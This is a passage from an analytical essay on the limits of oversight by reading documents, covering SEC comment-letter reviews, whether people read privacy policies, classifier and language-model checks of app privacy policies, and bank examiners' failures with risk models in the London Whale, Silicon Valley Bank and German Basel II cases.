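*Examining the Examiners* (Kubic, 2021) reports that the staff found an error that led to a restatement in 4.6 percent of these reviews. Companies eventually restated their accounts for 13.6 percent of the periods under review. If the second figure includes the first, as it appears to, reviewers caught about a third of the errors that led to restatements.

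Two related studies give different rates for how often SEC reviews catch financial reporting errors. Kubic put the rate at 47.6 percent in a CLS Blue Sky Blog post about an earlier draft, *How Effective Is the SEC in Identifying Financial Reporting Errors?* Hills, Kubic and Mayew (2020) found a rate of 26.8 percent in *SEC Disclosure Regulation of State Sponsors of Terrorism and Financial Reporting Oversight*, counting an error as caught only if the SEC's letter had raised the same topic and the company restated during the review or within 135 days. Differences in such definitions probably explain much of the gap.

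| Study | Reviews with a later restatement | Error caught by the SEC | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubic, earlier draft | 13.3% | 6.3% | 47.6% |
| Hills and colleagues | 11.8% | 3.2% | 26.8% |
| Kubic, published version | 13.6% | 4.6% | about 34% |

All three rates are probably too high as estimates for the whole program because they leave out errors that nobody found and reviews that ended without a letter. The SEC reviewed about 3,400 companies in fiscal year 2024, and about a quarter of those reviews led to a letter, according to Deloitte's *SEC comment letter industry insights and trends*. If Kubic's published rates applied to those roughly 850 reviews, the staff would catch 39 errors and miss 77. If 5 percent (an invented figure) of the other 2,550 companies had errors that later surfaced, that would add 128 misses, and the detection rate for all reviews would drop to 16 percent.

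Reviewers miss some kinds of errors more often than others. Hills and colleagues found a rate of 36.9 percent for severe errors. In the earlier draft, reviewers were better at spotting errors connected with fraud and worse at spotting errors in income taxes.

Larger review teams caught more errors, and Kubic traced this to the number of accountants on them. A restatement corrects a breach of accounting rules, and an accountant who has applied a rule is more likely to notice when a few lines in a note don't fit it. Lawyers look for other faults, such as a missing legal disclosure, and fixing these seldom requires a restatement, so counting restatements captures little of what lawyers find. The result still matters for hiring, because an office can keep its headcount steady but become worse at finding accounting errors if it has fewer accountants. Kubic found no economically significant link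 between examiners' performance and their pay or career incentives.

Reviewers also do worse when other work arrives unexpectedly. The SEC can't predict when companies will rush to merge or sell shares, and those filings need prompt attention. *Unexpected SEC Resource Constraints and Comment Letter Quality* (Ege, Glenn and Robinson, 2019) compares SEC letters about annual and quarterly reports from periods with abnormally many and abnormally few merger and share-sale filings. The letters were worse in the busy periods, and so were the companies' responses. In the quarter after a busy-period review ended, share prices also reacted less to the company's earnings, which suggests that investors learned less from the figures. The comparison is useful because a wave of mergers elsewhere has little to do with the quality of one company's annual report. It is imperfect because such waves tend to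 come in strong markets, when companies may also report differently.

Hills and colleagues studied a distraction the SEC created when its staff began asking companies about business with countries that the US government lists as state sponsors of terrorism. Staff asked Mattel about a news article on Barbie dolls in Iranian shops, and Kraft Heinz about reports of its ketchup in Cuba. The share of letters with such a question rose from about 2 percent in 2005 to 12 percent by 2018. When staff asked one, they were 44 to 65 percent less likely to catch an accounting error in that review, and they raised fewer accounting topics in their letters.

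Another possible explanation is that global companies have both more dealings with such countries and more complicated accounts. But Hills and colleagues still found the gap when they compared similar companies, and they found no such effect for questions about other kinds of risk. They also used the number of recent terrorist attacks worldwide to predict when the SEC would ask about terrorism, since attacks should not affect how hard a company's errors are to find. That test is less convincing because attacks became more common over the same years in which the division's staff shifted from accountants toward lawyers, and the change in staff could have produced some of the same pattern.

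### Fewer letters, and later ones

In 2025 the SEC began publishing fewer of these reviews. Olga Usvyatsky, an analyst who tracks comment letters, counted 263 reviews of annual and quarterly reports released between January and April, 26 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to *Disclosure Reviews* (2025). *Corp Fin Comment Trends* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that by early March 2026 the SEC had published 423 exchanges that began in 2025, compared with totals of 975 for 2024 and 1,485 for 2016.

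Some of the missing letters are only late. Jenkins (2025) reported in *SEC Review* that the delay between the end of a review and publication grew from 28 days in April 2025 to 100 days in August. By March 2026 it was about five months. A group of law professors blamed the fall in letters on staff cuts. Usvyatsky was more cautious, because outsiders can't see how many reviews the staff carry out or why they decide to send a letter. Deloitte found an 11 percent drop in reviews with letters in the twelve months to July 2025, which suggests a real decline, though a smaller one than in the raw counts.

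Reviews stopped when the government shut down in October and November 2025. By the time staff returned, more than 1,000 registration statements, the documents that companies file before they sell securities, had piled up, and staff paused annual report reviews to clear the backlog. At a conference in March 2026, SEC staff said that those reviews had restarted in smaller numbers than before but would still satisfy the three-year rule (Dunshee 2026, *Corp Fin's Disclosure Review Program*). Ege and colleagues had studied the same kind of pressure, but in 2026 the SEC also had fewer people to handle it. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, found that 14 percent of the division's employees left in fiscal year 2025.

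The SEC could do about a quarter fewer reviews than in 2023 and 2024 and still comply with the law. The cut would fall on elective reviews, which staff choose to do because a company looks risky. A minimum review frequency protects coverage, but it can lead a shrinking office to shift toward routine cases.

The reviews that remain still find serious faults. *Recent SEC Comment Letters Point to Continued Accounting Scrutiny* (Usvyatsky, 2026) described restatements that followed SEC comments at Century Aluminum and a smaller company, MineralRite. The SEC had not yet published the letters for some of the recent cases Usvyatsky found. It released only 8 exchanges in March 2026, 6 in April and 19 in May.

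### Who else reads annual reports

The SEC's limits would matter less if investors read the reports closely themselves, but few seem to. In *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors*, Loughran and McDonald (2017) counted requests in the database's server logs, excluding those that appeared to come from software. The average annual report drew only 28.4 requests immediately after filing. The count misses people who get reports from a company's website or a commercial data service, and investors presumably used some of the excluded software. One reader with enough money to move the share price may also be enough. Still, 28.4 requests is very few for a document that thousands of shareholders could use.

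The reports that most need careful reading may also be the hardest to read. Li (2008), in *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence*, scored reports with the Fog index, a rough estimate of the years of schooling a text demands:

*Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)*

Companies with lower earnings wrote longer reports that scored as harder to read. Managers may be hiding bad news, or bad news may take more explaining, and the scores can't be used to tell which. Loughran and McDonald objected in 2014 that the index counts words such as "company" and "operations" as difficult because of their syllables, though investors know these words well. This objection doesn't affect the finding about length, which doesn't depend on syllables.

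*Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) offers better evidence that investors overlook what companies tell them. (Cohen also worked on the study of December drug approvals.) Companies tend to copy most of last year's report into this year's, so a change in wording often means that something has happened. Companies whose reports changed a lot from the previous year later had lower share returns than those whose reports changed little. Buying shares in the companies with the least changed reports and betting against those with the most changed would have earned up to 1.88 percent a month, with the largest gains coming from comparing only the sections on risk factors. Changes also predicted lower profits and bankruptcies.

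Prices hardly moved when the reports came out. They adjusted over the following months, as the news reached investors in other ways. The information was public and valuable, and a reader could have found it by comparing the report with the previous year's. Trading costs would have reduced the returns, and the gap may have narrowed since investors learned of the study.

Private readers of company filings can also miss or ignore misconduct, though defenders of the system argue that the state need not read everything because auditors, analysts, short sellers and shareholders' lawyers have their own reasons to. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved its accounts. All 15 analysts at major Wall Street firms who covered the company were recommending its shares when news of the misconduct broke, and ten still did three weeks later, after Enron had announced that it would restate more than four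 years of results. The analysts' employers wanted Enron's investment banking business. The credit rating agencies had no such conflict, according to the Senate committee's staff, but they rated Enron's debt a safe investment until four days before the bankruptcy.

Some private readers did much better. The pension manager TIAA-CREF kept Enron out of its actively managed portfolio as early as 1998 because so many of the company's affiliates were off its balance sheet. James Chanos, a short seller, told Congress in 2002 that his firm had started with Enron's annual report for 1999. The firm read the notes on related parties repeatedly but could not work out what the deals meant, and in November 2000 it began betting against the shares. Both investors could protect their own clients, but neither had a duty to warn the public, and Enron's employees went on holding its shares in their retirement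 accounts.

Shareholders' lawyers usually sue after a share price has fallen, by which time someone else has generally found the problem. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traces how alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 came to light. Employees, who had seen the company from inside, revealed 17 percent of them, auditors about 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent.

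In a later paper, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same three economists estimated how much fraud all these watchers miss. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, new auditors and others examined its former clients unusually closely, and more old frauds surfaced among them than among comparable companies. The economists estimated from the difference that only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times. The calculation assumes that Andersen's clients were no more likely to commit fraud than other companies. If the estimate is roughly right, private readers add a good deal to the SEC's work, but most fraud still goes undiscovered.

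Private readers also depend on the state to make companies publish and to punish lies. Randall (2026), in *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins*, reports that the SEC brought 71 percent fewer enforcement actions against public companies in fiscal year 2026 than the year before. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, also wants shorter reports and has warned against "burying shareholders in an avalanche of immaterial information". In May 2026 the SEC proposed lighter rules for about 81 percent of domestic companies. Those companies could leave risk factors out of their periodic reports and go without an auditor's opinion on their internal controls, as the law professor Georgiev (2026) pointed out in a comment to the agency. The plan was still a proposal in late October. Shorter reports might well get more readers, but *Lazy Prices* found the most valuable warnings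 in the risk factors.

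## Privacy notices and the public as overseer

A privacy policy is a company's description of the personal data it collects and what it does with them. In theory, users oversee the company by reading the policy and going elsewhere if the terms are bad. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, settled on this approach in the late 1990s because it feared that new laws would stifle a young internet. A 1998 report for the agency found that 92 percent of American commercial websites collected some data but only 14 percent gave full notice of their practices. The FTC pressed companies to post policies voluntarily, and every year more did. McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, asked how long users would need to read these policies.

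### The 244-hour estimate

The calculation multiplies three numbers:

*Hours per year = websites visited × (words per policy ÷ words read per minute) ÷ 60*

McDonald and Cranor measured the length of privacy policies on 75 popular websites and took 2,514 words as typical. At 250 words a minute, one policy takes about ten minutes to read. They estimated that an average American visited 1,462 different websites a year, so reading each site's policy once would take 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day. Varying the policy length and the number of websites gave a range of 181 to 304 hours a year.

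Reading speed makes little difference. At Brysbaert's average of 238 words a minute, the total is 257 hours. The number of websites matters far more. It is also the weakest of the three inputs, because the measurement company Nielsen counted websites by the week and the month but not by the year. McDonald and Cranor multiplied about 171 sites a month by twelve, then cut the result by 29 percent to allow for repeat visits, based on how much people's browsing overlapped from week to week. If people instead returned to the same 171 sites every month, reading each policy once would take 29 hours.

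The estimate also depends on which policies are sampled. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022) used policies from 996 websites and estimated a year's reading at 190 hours for 2008. *Privacy Policies over Time* (2020), which drew on a million documents, found a median of 876 words in early 2009. A year's reading at that length would take 85 hours, though a median leaves out the extra time that very long policies take. Policies have grown since then. The median reached 1,522 words by late 2019, and *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* put the yearly total for 2021 above 400 hours, still assuming 1,462 websites.

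McDonald and Cranor also estimated the cost of the reading time at $781 billion a year for the United States. American online advertising was then worth about $21 billion a year. Most of that $781 billion comes from valuing an hour at work at twice the average wage and an hour at home at a quarter of it. If people did all the reading at home, the cost would fall to about $242 billion.

Even the lowest of these figures is a lot of time for users to spend. By comparison, Americans spent an average of 26 hours in 2000 on their federal income taxes, a task the law requires. Users may also need to read a policy more than once to understand it. When McDonald and Cranor gave people policies of various lengths and five simple questions to answer, the median time was between 18 and 26 minutes.

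### What people do with the notices

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invented a social network called NameDrop and asked 543 undergraduates to join it. The sign-up page let them accept the privacy policy without opening it, and 74 percent did. The policy would have taken about half an hour to read. Students who opened it spent an average of a little over a minute on it, and half of them left within 14 seconds.

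Everyone then had to go through the terms of service, where the researchers had planted two clauses. One let NameDrop share users' data with the National Security Agency and with employers, and the other required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Ninety-three percent accepted the terms, and 98 percent missed the clauses. Those who refused had spent 90 seconds longer on the terms than those who accepted. One participant, quoted in Obar's 2016 submission to Canada's privacy commissioner, complained of "a massive amount of boring pages about privacy and security".

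Older people did only slightly better. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022), in *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”*, repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over. This time the terms required users to give up a kidney or other "redundant organ". About 78 percent skipped the privacy policy and 83 percent accepted the terms. In a 2019 survey they cite, 65 percent of people over 50 said they read such policies, so surveys are a poor guide to what users do.

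The participants had less at stake than real customers. They knew they were taking part in university research, and the researchers told the older group they could delete their accounts afterward. Some participants may also have seen the clause about the kidney and taken it for a joke.

Software shoppers had their own money at stake but read no more than the students did. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the license agreement. In an earlier version of the paper (2009), which covered 120,545 visits to software retailers in January 2007, people opened a license 55 times. Half of those readers closed it within 29 seconds, though an average license took about nine minutes to read. The shoppers did not know that anyone was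 studying their interest in licenses, so their behavior is better evidence than the students'. Licenses differ from privacy policies, but there is little reason to think that people read one more carefully than the other.

### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think results like these are unavoidable. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they surveyed rules on loans, medical consent, contracts and much else, and argued that a disclosure helps only if every step in a long series succeeds. Lawmakers must choose the right information, companies must present it clearly, and readers must notice it, understand it and use it well. If each of these five steps independently worked 70 percent of the time (an invented figure), all five would work only 17 percent of the time. The reader's steps are especially doubtful. In one study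 they cite, 40 percent of a fairly well-educated group could not solve a basic probability problem or turn a percentage into a proportion.

Their main argument is what they call the accumulation problem. They follow an imaginary consumer, Chris, who reads every disclosure in an ordinary day. Chris reads the warnings on the vitamins and the toaster cord, a towing company's charges, the terms of two news websites, a form about the risks of a flu shot and a 2,023-word privacy notice from the pharmacy. In the evening Chris starts on the papers for refinancing a house, the one large decision of the day, and falls asleep. Each notice might be worth reading if it were the only one. A clearer privacy policy would therefore solve little, because people would still have hundreds of other disclosures to read.

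Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that disclosure can leave people worse off. A court may uphold an oppressive contract term because the company disclosed it properly, and legislators who have passed a disclosure rule may feel they have dealt with the problem. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

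This verdict is about ordinary people facing unfamiliar choices. Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that people become expert at decisions they make regularly. A paid examiner of safety documents would gain expertise in this way. An examiner can still receive too many documents, but an agency can respond by hiring a second one, whereas a user has no similar way to add reading time.

### Whether a few careful readers can protect the rest

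Many economists and some judges have replied that not everyone needs to read the terms. A company usually can't tell careful buyers from careless ones, so if enough careful buyers reject bad terms, it has to offer good terms to everybody.

Bakos and colleagues worked out how many readers this would take. Suppose that a company earns a profit *m* on each sale with bad terms, that good terms would cost it *c* more per sale, and that a share *r* of buyers read the terms and refuse bad ones. With bad terms it loses the readers and earns *(1 − r)m* per potential buyer. With good terms it keeps everyone but earns only *m − c*. Good terms pay when

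*m − c ≥ (1 − r)m*, or *r ≥ c ÷ m*

Bakos and colleagues estimated that a year of technical support, their example of a good term, costs about 20 percent of the software's price. An extra copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, so *m* is close to the full price, and about 20 percent of buyers would have to read the license to win that term. By their most generous measure, 0.17 percent did. That many readers could only win terms that cost the company 11 cents or less on a $64 program, the median price in the sample. A company that made more than 11 cents by selling a customer's data would have no reason to stop.

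Shoppers might have learned about the terms elsewhere, so Bakos and colleagues also looked at visits to 25 popular review and news sites. Among 148,552 shopping sessions, they found three in which the shopper had looked at information about license terms. They could not rule out that companies offer decent terms to protect their reputations, which would help buyers even if none of them read the terms.

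Companies can also give careful readers a better deal without offering it to everyone else. Ben-Shahar and Schneider give the example of Comcast, a cable company that let customers keep their right to sue if they opted out of arbitration within 30 days of receiving their agreement. Only customers who read the fine print would have known this. A careful shopper who walks away costs the company one sale but doesn't warn other shoppers, unlike an investor with enough money to move a share price.

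Organizations could read privacy policies on users' behalf. Obar suggested that governments support such services, much as they help people with their taxes. In one early attempt, a private body called TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, but a 2003 study cited by McDonald and Cranor found that companies with its seal typically offered less protection than those without it. Consumer groups have a better record, though Ben-Shahar and Schneider note that these groups often rely on product tests and customers' experiences rather than disclosures.

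### Short and standard notices

If privacy notices are too long, companies could publish shorter ones. Banks' notices used to require the reading skills of a third- or fourth-year college student. In 2009, US regulators issued a model privacy notice for banks, built around a table of reasons a bank might share customers' data. For each reason, the table shows whether the bank does so and whether the customer can limit it. Someone choosing between two banks can compare them row by row.

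Experiments with other brief notices are somewhat encouraging. In a 2013 experiment that Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe, almost 80 percent of people who saw only a link to a policy accepted it unread, but people who saw a 451-word policy directly on the page spent close to a minute on it, about half the time needed to read it in full. McDonald and Cranor report a test of Privacy Finder, a search engine that marked each website with icons showing how well its policy matched the user's preferences. Shoppers paid more to buy from sites with better ratings. The icons depended on websites publishing their policies in a machine-readable format called P3P, which most internet users had never come across.

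Ben-Shahar and Schneider concede that very simple disclosures can work. Los Angeles County makes restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window, and the grades seem to have influenced customers and led restaurants to clean up. But a hygiene grade concerns one fact that matters to nearly every diner, whereas the privacy risks that worry people vary from user to user. Some subjects are hard to simplify. A carefully simplified guide to prostate cancer still required a seventh-grade reading level, which they say would exclude roughly half the population. Lawmakers also tend to add new items to a short form until it is long again.

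A restaurant's grade also has the advantage of being based on an inspector's visit to the kitchen, while a bank fills in its own privacy table. Shortening the form makes the bank's claims easier to read, but it doesn't make them more likely to be true.

### How an unread promise becomes enforceable

The FTC can punish a company for breaking a promise even if no customer read it. In the web's early years, American websites did not have to post a privacy policy, but once a company posted one, the FTC could treat a breach of it as a deceptive practice. The agency has to show that a claim was likely to mislead customers, but it does not have to find a customer who relied on the claim.

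The FTC went further in its case against CartManager, which supplied shopping-cart software to online stores. The stores promised their customers that they would not sell their data, but CartManager secretly rented out the customer lists. CartManager had no privacy policy of its own to break, so the FTC argued that it had acted unfairly by violating the stores' policies. CartManager settled in March 2005.

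The settlement suggests that a document can create liability even if its intended readers ignore it. But to expose the breach, somebody had to find out what CartManager was doing with the lists, because even a careful reader would have found nothing objectionable in the stores' policies. One case can't show how many broken promises the FTC never hears about.

### Checking policies against apps

An app is easier to investigate than a company's private dealings, because researchers can download it and examine its code. In *MAPS*, Zimmeck, Story and colleagues (2019) did this for 1,035,853 Android apps from Google's app store. One part of their system identifies the practices an app's privacy policy discloses, such as collecting the phone's location. Another part searches the app's code for the same practices. The system flags a potential violation if the code contains a practice that the policy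 doesn't disclose.

About 12 percent of the apps had at least one potential violation involving location. According to *On the (Un)Reliability of Privacy Policies in Android Apps* (2020), the system found a policy page for only 50.5 percent, which left many with no policy to compare with the code.

The system can make mistakes in reading the policy or in reading the code. Researchers usually grade the first kind of work by precision, the share of a program's findings that are right, and recall, the share of the true cases it finds. The F1 score combines the two:

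*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

Story, Zimmeck and colleagues (2019), in *Natural language processing for mobile app privacy compliance*, reported F1 scores between 78 and 100 percent for recognizing that a policy does not disclose a practice. This is the relevant test because a missing disclosure triggers a flag. *Longitudinal Compliance Analysis of Android Applications with Privacy Policies* (2021) reported accuracy of 91 to 100 percent for a similar set of classifiers. Accuracy is a more flattering measure, because if only five policies in a hundred mention a practice, a program that always answers "not mentioned" will be 95 percent accurate.

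Errors in reading the code are harder to count. The system examines code without running the app, so it may flag an instruction that the app never carries out. *On the (Un)Reliability of Privacy Policies in Android Apps* objected that this method makes it hard to tell which violations are real. Running an app and recording what it sends would settle many cases, but it takes longer. The 12 percent is therefore best read as suspected violations.

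The list contains about 125,000 apps. At one hour per app, investigating them all would take 78 people a year. The Usable Privacy Policy Project (2019), a research program on automated reading of privacy policies, piloted a tool of this kind with the FTC and California's attorney general. With such a tool, these offices would still have to choose which apps to pursue, but they could start from evidence about what the apps do.

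### Language models as readers

Language models have made it much easier to automate the reading of privacy policies. *An LLM-enabled semantic-centric framework to consume privacy policies* (2025) reported F1 scores of about 90 percent or higher on most tasks for its best models. These models were particularly good at recognizing when a passage contained nothing relevant, so they seldom invented disclosures.

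*A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared two general-purpose models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with six specialized tools from before the era of language models. The comparison used the privacy policies of ten popular apps, which averaged about 5,300 words. One of the older tools, PolicyLint, looks for contradictions, such as a company writing that it collects no personal information and then that it collects email addresses. It flagged five, all in the policy of the clothing retailer Shein, and all were false alarms. The language models found substantially more contradictions and matched or beat the older tools at nearly everything else.

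In another test, Aryal and colleagues compared the models' labels with those that experts had given to an older set of policies.

| What the models had to identify | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Data the company collects itself | 81.8% | 70.9% |
| Data it shares with others | 91.4% | 70.8% |

The models missed about three in ten of the experts' labels. Experts also disagree, and Aryal and colleagues judged the models' scores comparable to the agreement between human annotators. The models date from January 2026 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

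Better reading can't reveal a false statement that is clear and consistent, like the stores' promises in the CartManager case. Comparing two documents helps only a little. *PrivPRISM* (2026) looks for discrepancies between an app's privacy policy and the data-safety declaration in Google's store, but the developer supplies both, and they can agree and still be false. The cruder classifiers of 2019 could flag possible violations because Zimmeck and colleagues had the apps' code to compare with the text. Language models reviewing technical safety documents will need similar evidence, such as test data or access to the system, to catch a false claim about a safeguard.

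## Bank examiners and the models banks use to measure risk

Bank examiners check whether banks are sound and obey the rules. In the United States, they work for the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). They can demand internal documents, question staff and order a bank to fix a weakness, and at the largest banks some work on site all year. Anthropic has compared the resident evaluators it hosts to these examiners.

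Much of bank examiners' work concerns models, the statistical methods banks use to estimate quantities such as the chance that a borrower will default. Like the reader of a system card, an examiner reading a model's documentation understands the model less well than the people who built it.

Banks also gain from optimistic models. A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes mainly from shareholders and can absorb losses. Regulators compare it with the bank's assets, counting a risky loan for more than a safe one:

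*Capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets*

Under Basel II, the international rules that regulators agreed on in 2004, large banks may use their own models to set these weights if their supervisor approves. A model that estimates less risk makes the ratio look better, so the bank can lend more without raising money.

### Reviewing the reviewers

Model risk is the chance of harm from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued jointly with the OCC and known to bankers as SR 11-7, gives two main causes. A model may contain errors, or people may misunderstand its limits and use it for the wrong purpose. For example, a mortgage model built on ten years of rising house prices might work well until prices fall.

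The guidance relies on "effective challenge", which it defines as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. Reviewers need the right incentives, competence and influence to do this. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the model being approved has the wrong incentives. One who can't follow the mathematics will miss errors, and if the trading desk can ignore a reviewer, the errors that reviewer finds won't be corrected.

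Banks have their models checked by validation teams that did not build them and have no stake in the result. The team first examines a model's design and the evidence for it, then monitors whether staff use it as intended and whether markets or customers have changed. Finally, it compares the model's forecasts with what happened. If a model predicted that 2 percent of a group of borrowers would default and 4 percent did, the team should ask why, however good the documentation is. The Federal Reserve told banks in 2011 to review each model at least once a year and to document it in enough detail for an outsider to understand how it works.

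An examiner can therefore read the validators' reports and judge whether the team is competent, which takes much less time than rebuilding every model. Suppose, using invented figures, that a bank has 1,000 models and its validators find 60 percent of the serious faults. If examiners look at 50 of the models and find half of the faults the validators missed there, they raise the share of faults caught by only one percentage point (40% × 5% × 50% = 1%). If their criticism leads the bank to hire better validators, who find 70 percent, they raise it by ten points.

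The weakness of this arrangement is that an examiner sees the models mostly through the validators' work. If the validators are careless or give in to pressure, their reports may still look complete.

### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, had built positions so large that other traders called the London trader behind them the "London Whale". The fullest account is *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, which the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published in March 2013.

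The office measured its risk partly by value-at-risk, JPMorgan's estimate of the daily loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in twenty. In January 2012 the office's value-at-risk exceeded the office's limit and pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit. Executives temporarily raised the bank's limit to $140 million. At the end of the month the office switched to a new model, and its reported value-at-risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, though it had not sold the positions. The portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion by face value in the first quarter.

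Staff ran the new model by copying and pasting data from one spreadsheet to another, according to the bank's internal report, quoted in Fortune's *Damn Excel* (2013). To measure how much a price had moved, one formula divided the change by the sum of the old and new values instead of their average, which made every movement it measured look half as large as it was. If a price rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet calculated 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8 percent, instead of 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5 percent. In *How to Keep Your Spreadsheets Out of the Headlines* (2016), the actuary Campbell blamed the error for significantly understating the trading risk.

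It is hard to tell how much of the drop came from the error, because the new model also differed from the old one in design. In May 2012 the bank went back to the old model and restated the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million, a difference that reflects both the faulty formula and the design changes.

JPMorgan had a team of independent model reviewers, as the guidance required. They noticed that the manual process was prone to error but approved the model anyway. The developer worked for the office whose risk the model measured, and that office badly wanted a lower number. The bank formally had effective challenge, but its reviewers either had too little influence or didn't use enough of the influence they had.

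Comparing forecasts with results might have exposed the problem within weeks. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, losses will exceed a value-at-risk figure half the correct size on about one day in five, or about 12 days in 60 trading days instead of the expected 3. But the test works only if positions are priced accurately, and the subcommittee found that the traders had recorded theirs at favorable values to hide losses. JPMorgan later cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million.

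### What the examiners did with the breach reports

The OCC had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan, so unlike the SEC with Enron, it did not lack coverage. It also received the bank's routine risk reports. Between January and April 2012, the investment office exceeded its risk limits more than 330 times, and the bank reported breaches to the OCC as they continued.

The subcommittee concluded that the OCC did not investigate the trading behind the breaches or question a new model that had halved the reported risk. The OCC also did not notice when some monthly reports from the office stopped arriving. It began pressing the bank only after newspapers wrote about the Whale in April, and at first accepted assurances that there was nothing to worry about.

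Oversight failed at every stage. The bank filed incomplete information, telling the OCC little about the portfolio and leaving the office's results out of some reports. Examiners did not read the reports consistently, or one of them would have noticed that some were missing. The worst failure was in checking. Almost anyone can understand a breach report, which contains a figure and a limit, but its purpose is to make somebody ask what caused the breach. An examiner who asked in late January why the figure had halved might have found the spreadsheets before most of the portfolio's growth took place.

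In December 2010, OCC examiners had told the investment office to document its investment policies and risk limits properly. The head of the office objected strongly, and the OCC did not make sure the bank complied.

The examiners should have questioned the model, despite the real difficulty of their job. A change that halves an office's reported risk while its limits are under strain deserves attention, however many other notices arrive that week. The subcommittee did have the advantage of hindsight and subpoenas, while the examiners were overseeing a bank with about $2.3 trillion in assets, and hundreds of breach notices can make each new one seem routine. In September 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay about $920 million in penalties to US and British regulators.

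### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, after customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Seven weeks later, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published the Fed's own review, which describes examiners who had found many of the bank's weaknesses but acted on them too slowly.

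When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had identified weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but they did not issue a formal finding on the subject until November 2022. They were planning to lower its rating for this risk when the bank collapsed.

Silicon Valley Bank's calculations showed that rising interest rates would cost it more than its own limits allowed. In April 2022, managers changed the model to assume that customers would keep their deposits in the bank longer. Longer-lasting deposits balance long-term bonds better, so the estimated risk fell even though the bank had not changed its investments. Barr's review called the change poorly supported because the bank had little history with its many new deposits and customers tend to move money sooner when rates rise.

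The review gave several reasons for the delay. The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and stricter supervision for larger banks came in slowly. Staff also told the reviewers that a change in Federal Reserve policy had pressured them to gather more evidence before they criticized a bank. That account rests largely on interviews, and Barr had reason to blame a policy that predated his appointment. But GAO also concluded that the Federal Reserve had not escalated its concerns quickly enough. Capacity was probably part of the problem, since the banking sector's assets grew by 37 percent between 2016 and 2022 while the Federal Reserve's supervisory headcount fell by 3 percent.

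The capacity formula for safety documents counts a fault as caught once an examiner has found it. To count only the faults that somebody fixes in time, it needs a third factor:

*Share of faults fixed = coverage × detection rate × share of findings acted on in time*

As an example with invented figures, if examiners reviewed every bank and found 80 percent of the serious faults, but got only a quarter of those fixed in time, four out of five serious faults would remain. Hiring more people to find faults would help little.

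### Approved models that understated defaults

The two bank cases are failures at single institutions. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015) looked for errors in risk models across Germany's banks after the country adopted the Basel II rules in 2007. Supervisors had already reviewed these models, because a bank needed their approval before using a model to calculate its capital requirements.

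Banks moved to the new approach in stages and at different times, and many small ones never did. The three economists could therefore use data on individual loans to compare those that banks made under the model-based rules with those made under the older standard rules, which set fixed risk weights that did not depend on the bank's model. Both groups of loans went through the same recession in Germany during the financial crisis. Comparing defaults before and after 2007 alone would have mixed the effect of the new rules with that of the recession.

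The banks' estimates of the yearly chance of default were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. If a model put the chance at 1 percent, for instance, the true rate would have been between 1.5 and 2 percent. Loans made under the model-based approach also had higher default and loss rates than other loans, even though the rules required less capital for them.

The Basel II formula for company loans can calculate how much such an error changes the capital a bank must hold. The table assumes that a bank loses 45 percent of a defaulted loan and that loans last two and a half years, both standard values in the rules.

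| Yearly chance of default | Capital required for €100 million of loans |
|---|---|
| 1% (the model's estimate) | €7.4 million |
| 1.5% | €8.4 million |
| 2% | €9.2 million |

A bank that used the 1 percent estimate would hold 12 to 20 percent less capital than it should. The error would be hard to see in the documentation of any one model. Among 1,000 borrowers, it amounts to five to ten extra defaults a year, which a bank could easily attribute to bad luck.

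The banks seem to have known more than their models showed, because they charged higher interest on the loans they made under the model-based approach. This may be innocent, since a loan officer may know things about a borrower that a model leaves out. But a bank that had this information when it set the interest rate could also have used it to improve the model. Banks also had a strong incentive to keep their risk estimates low. Behn and colleagues found that large banks' capital requirements fell after the reform and that these banks expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks that had kept the standard rules.

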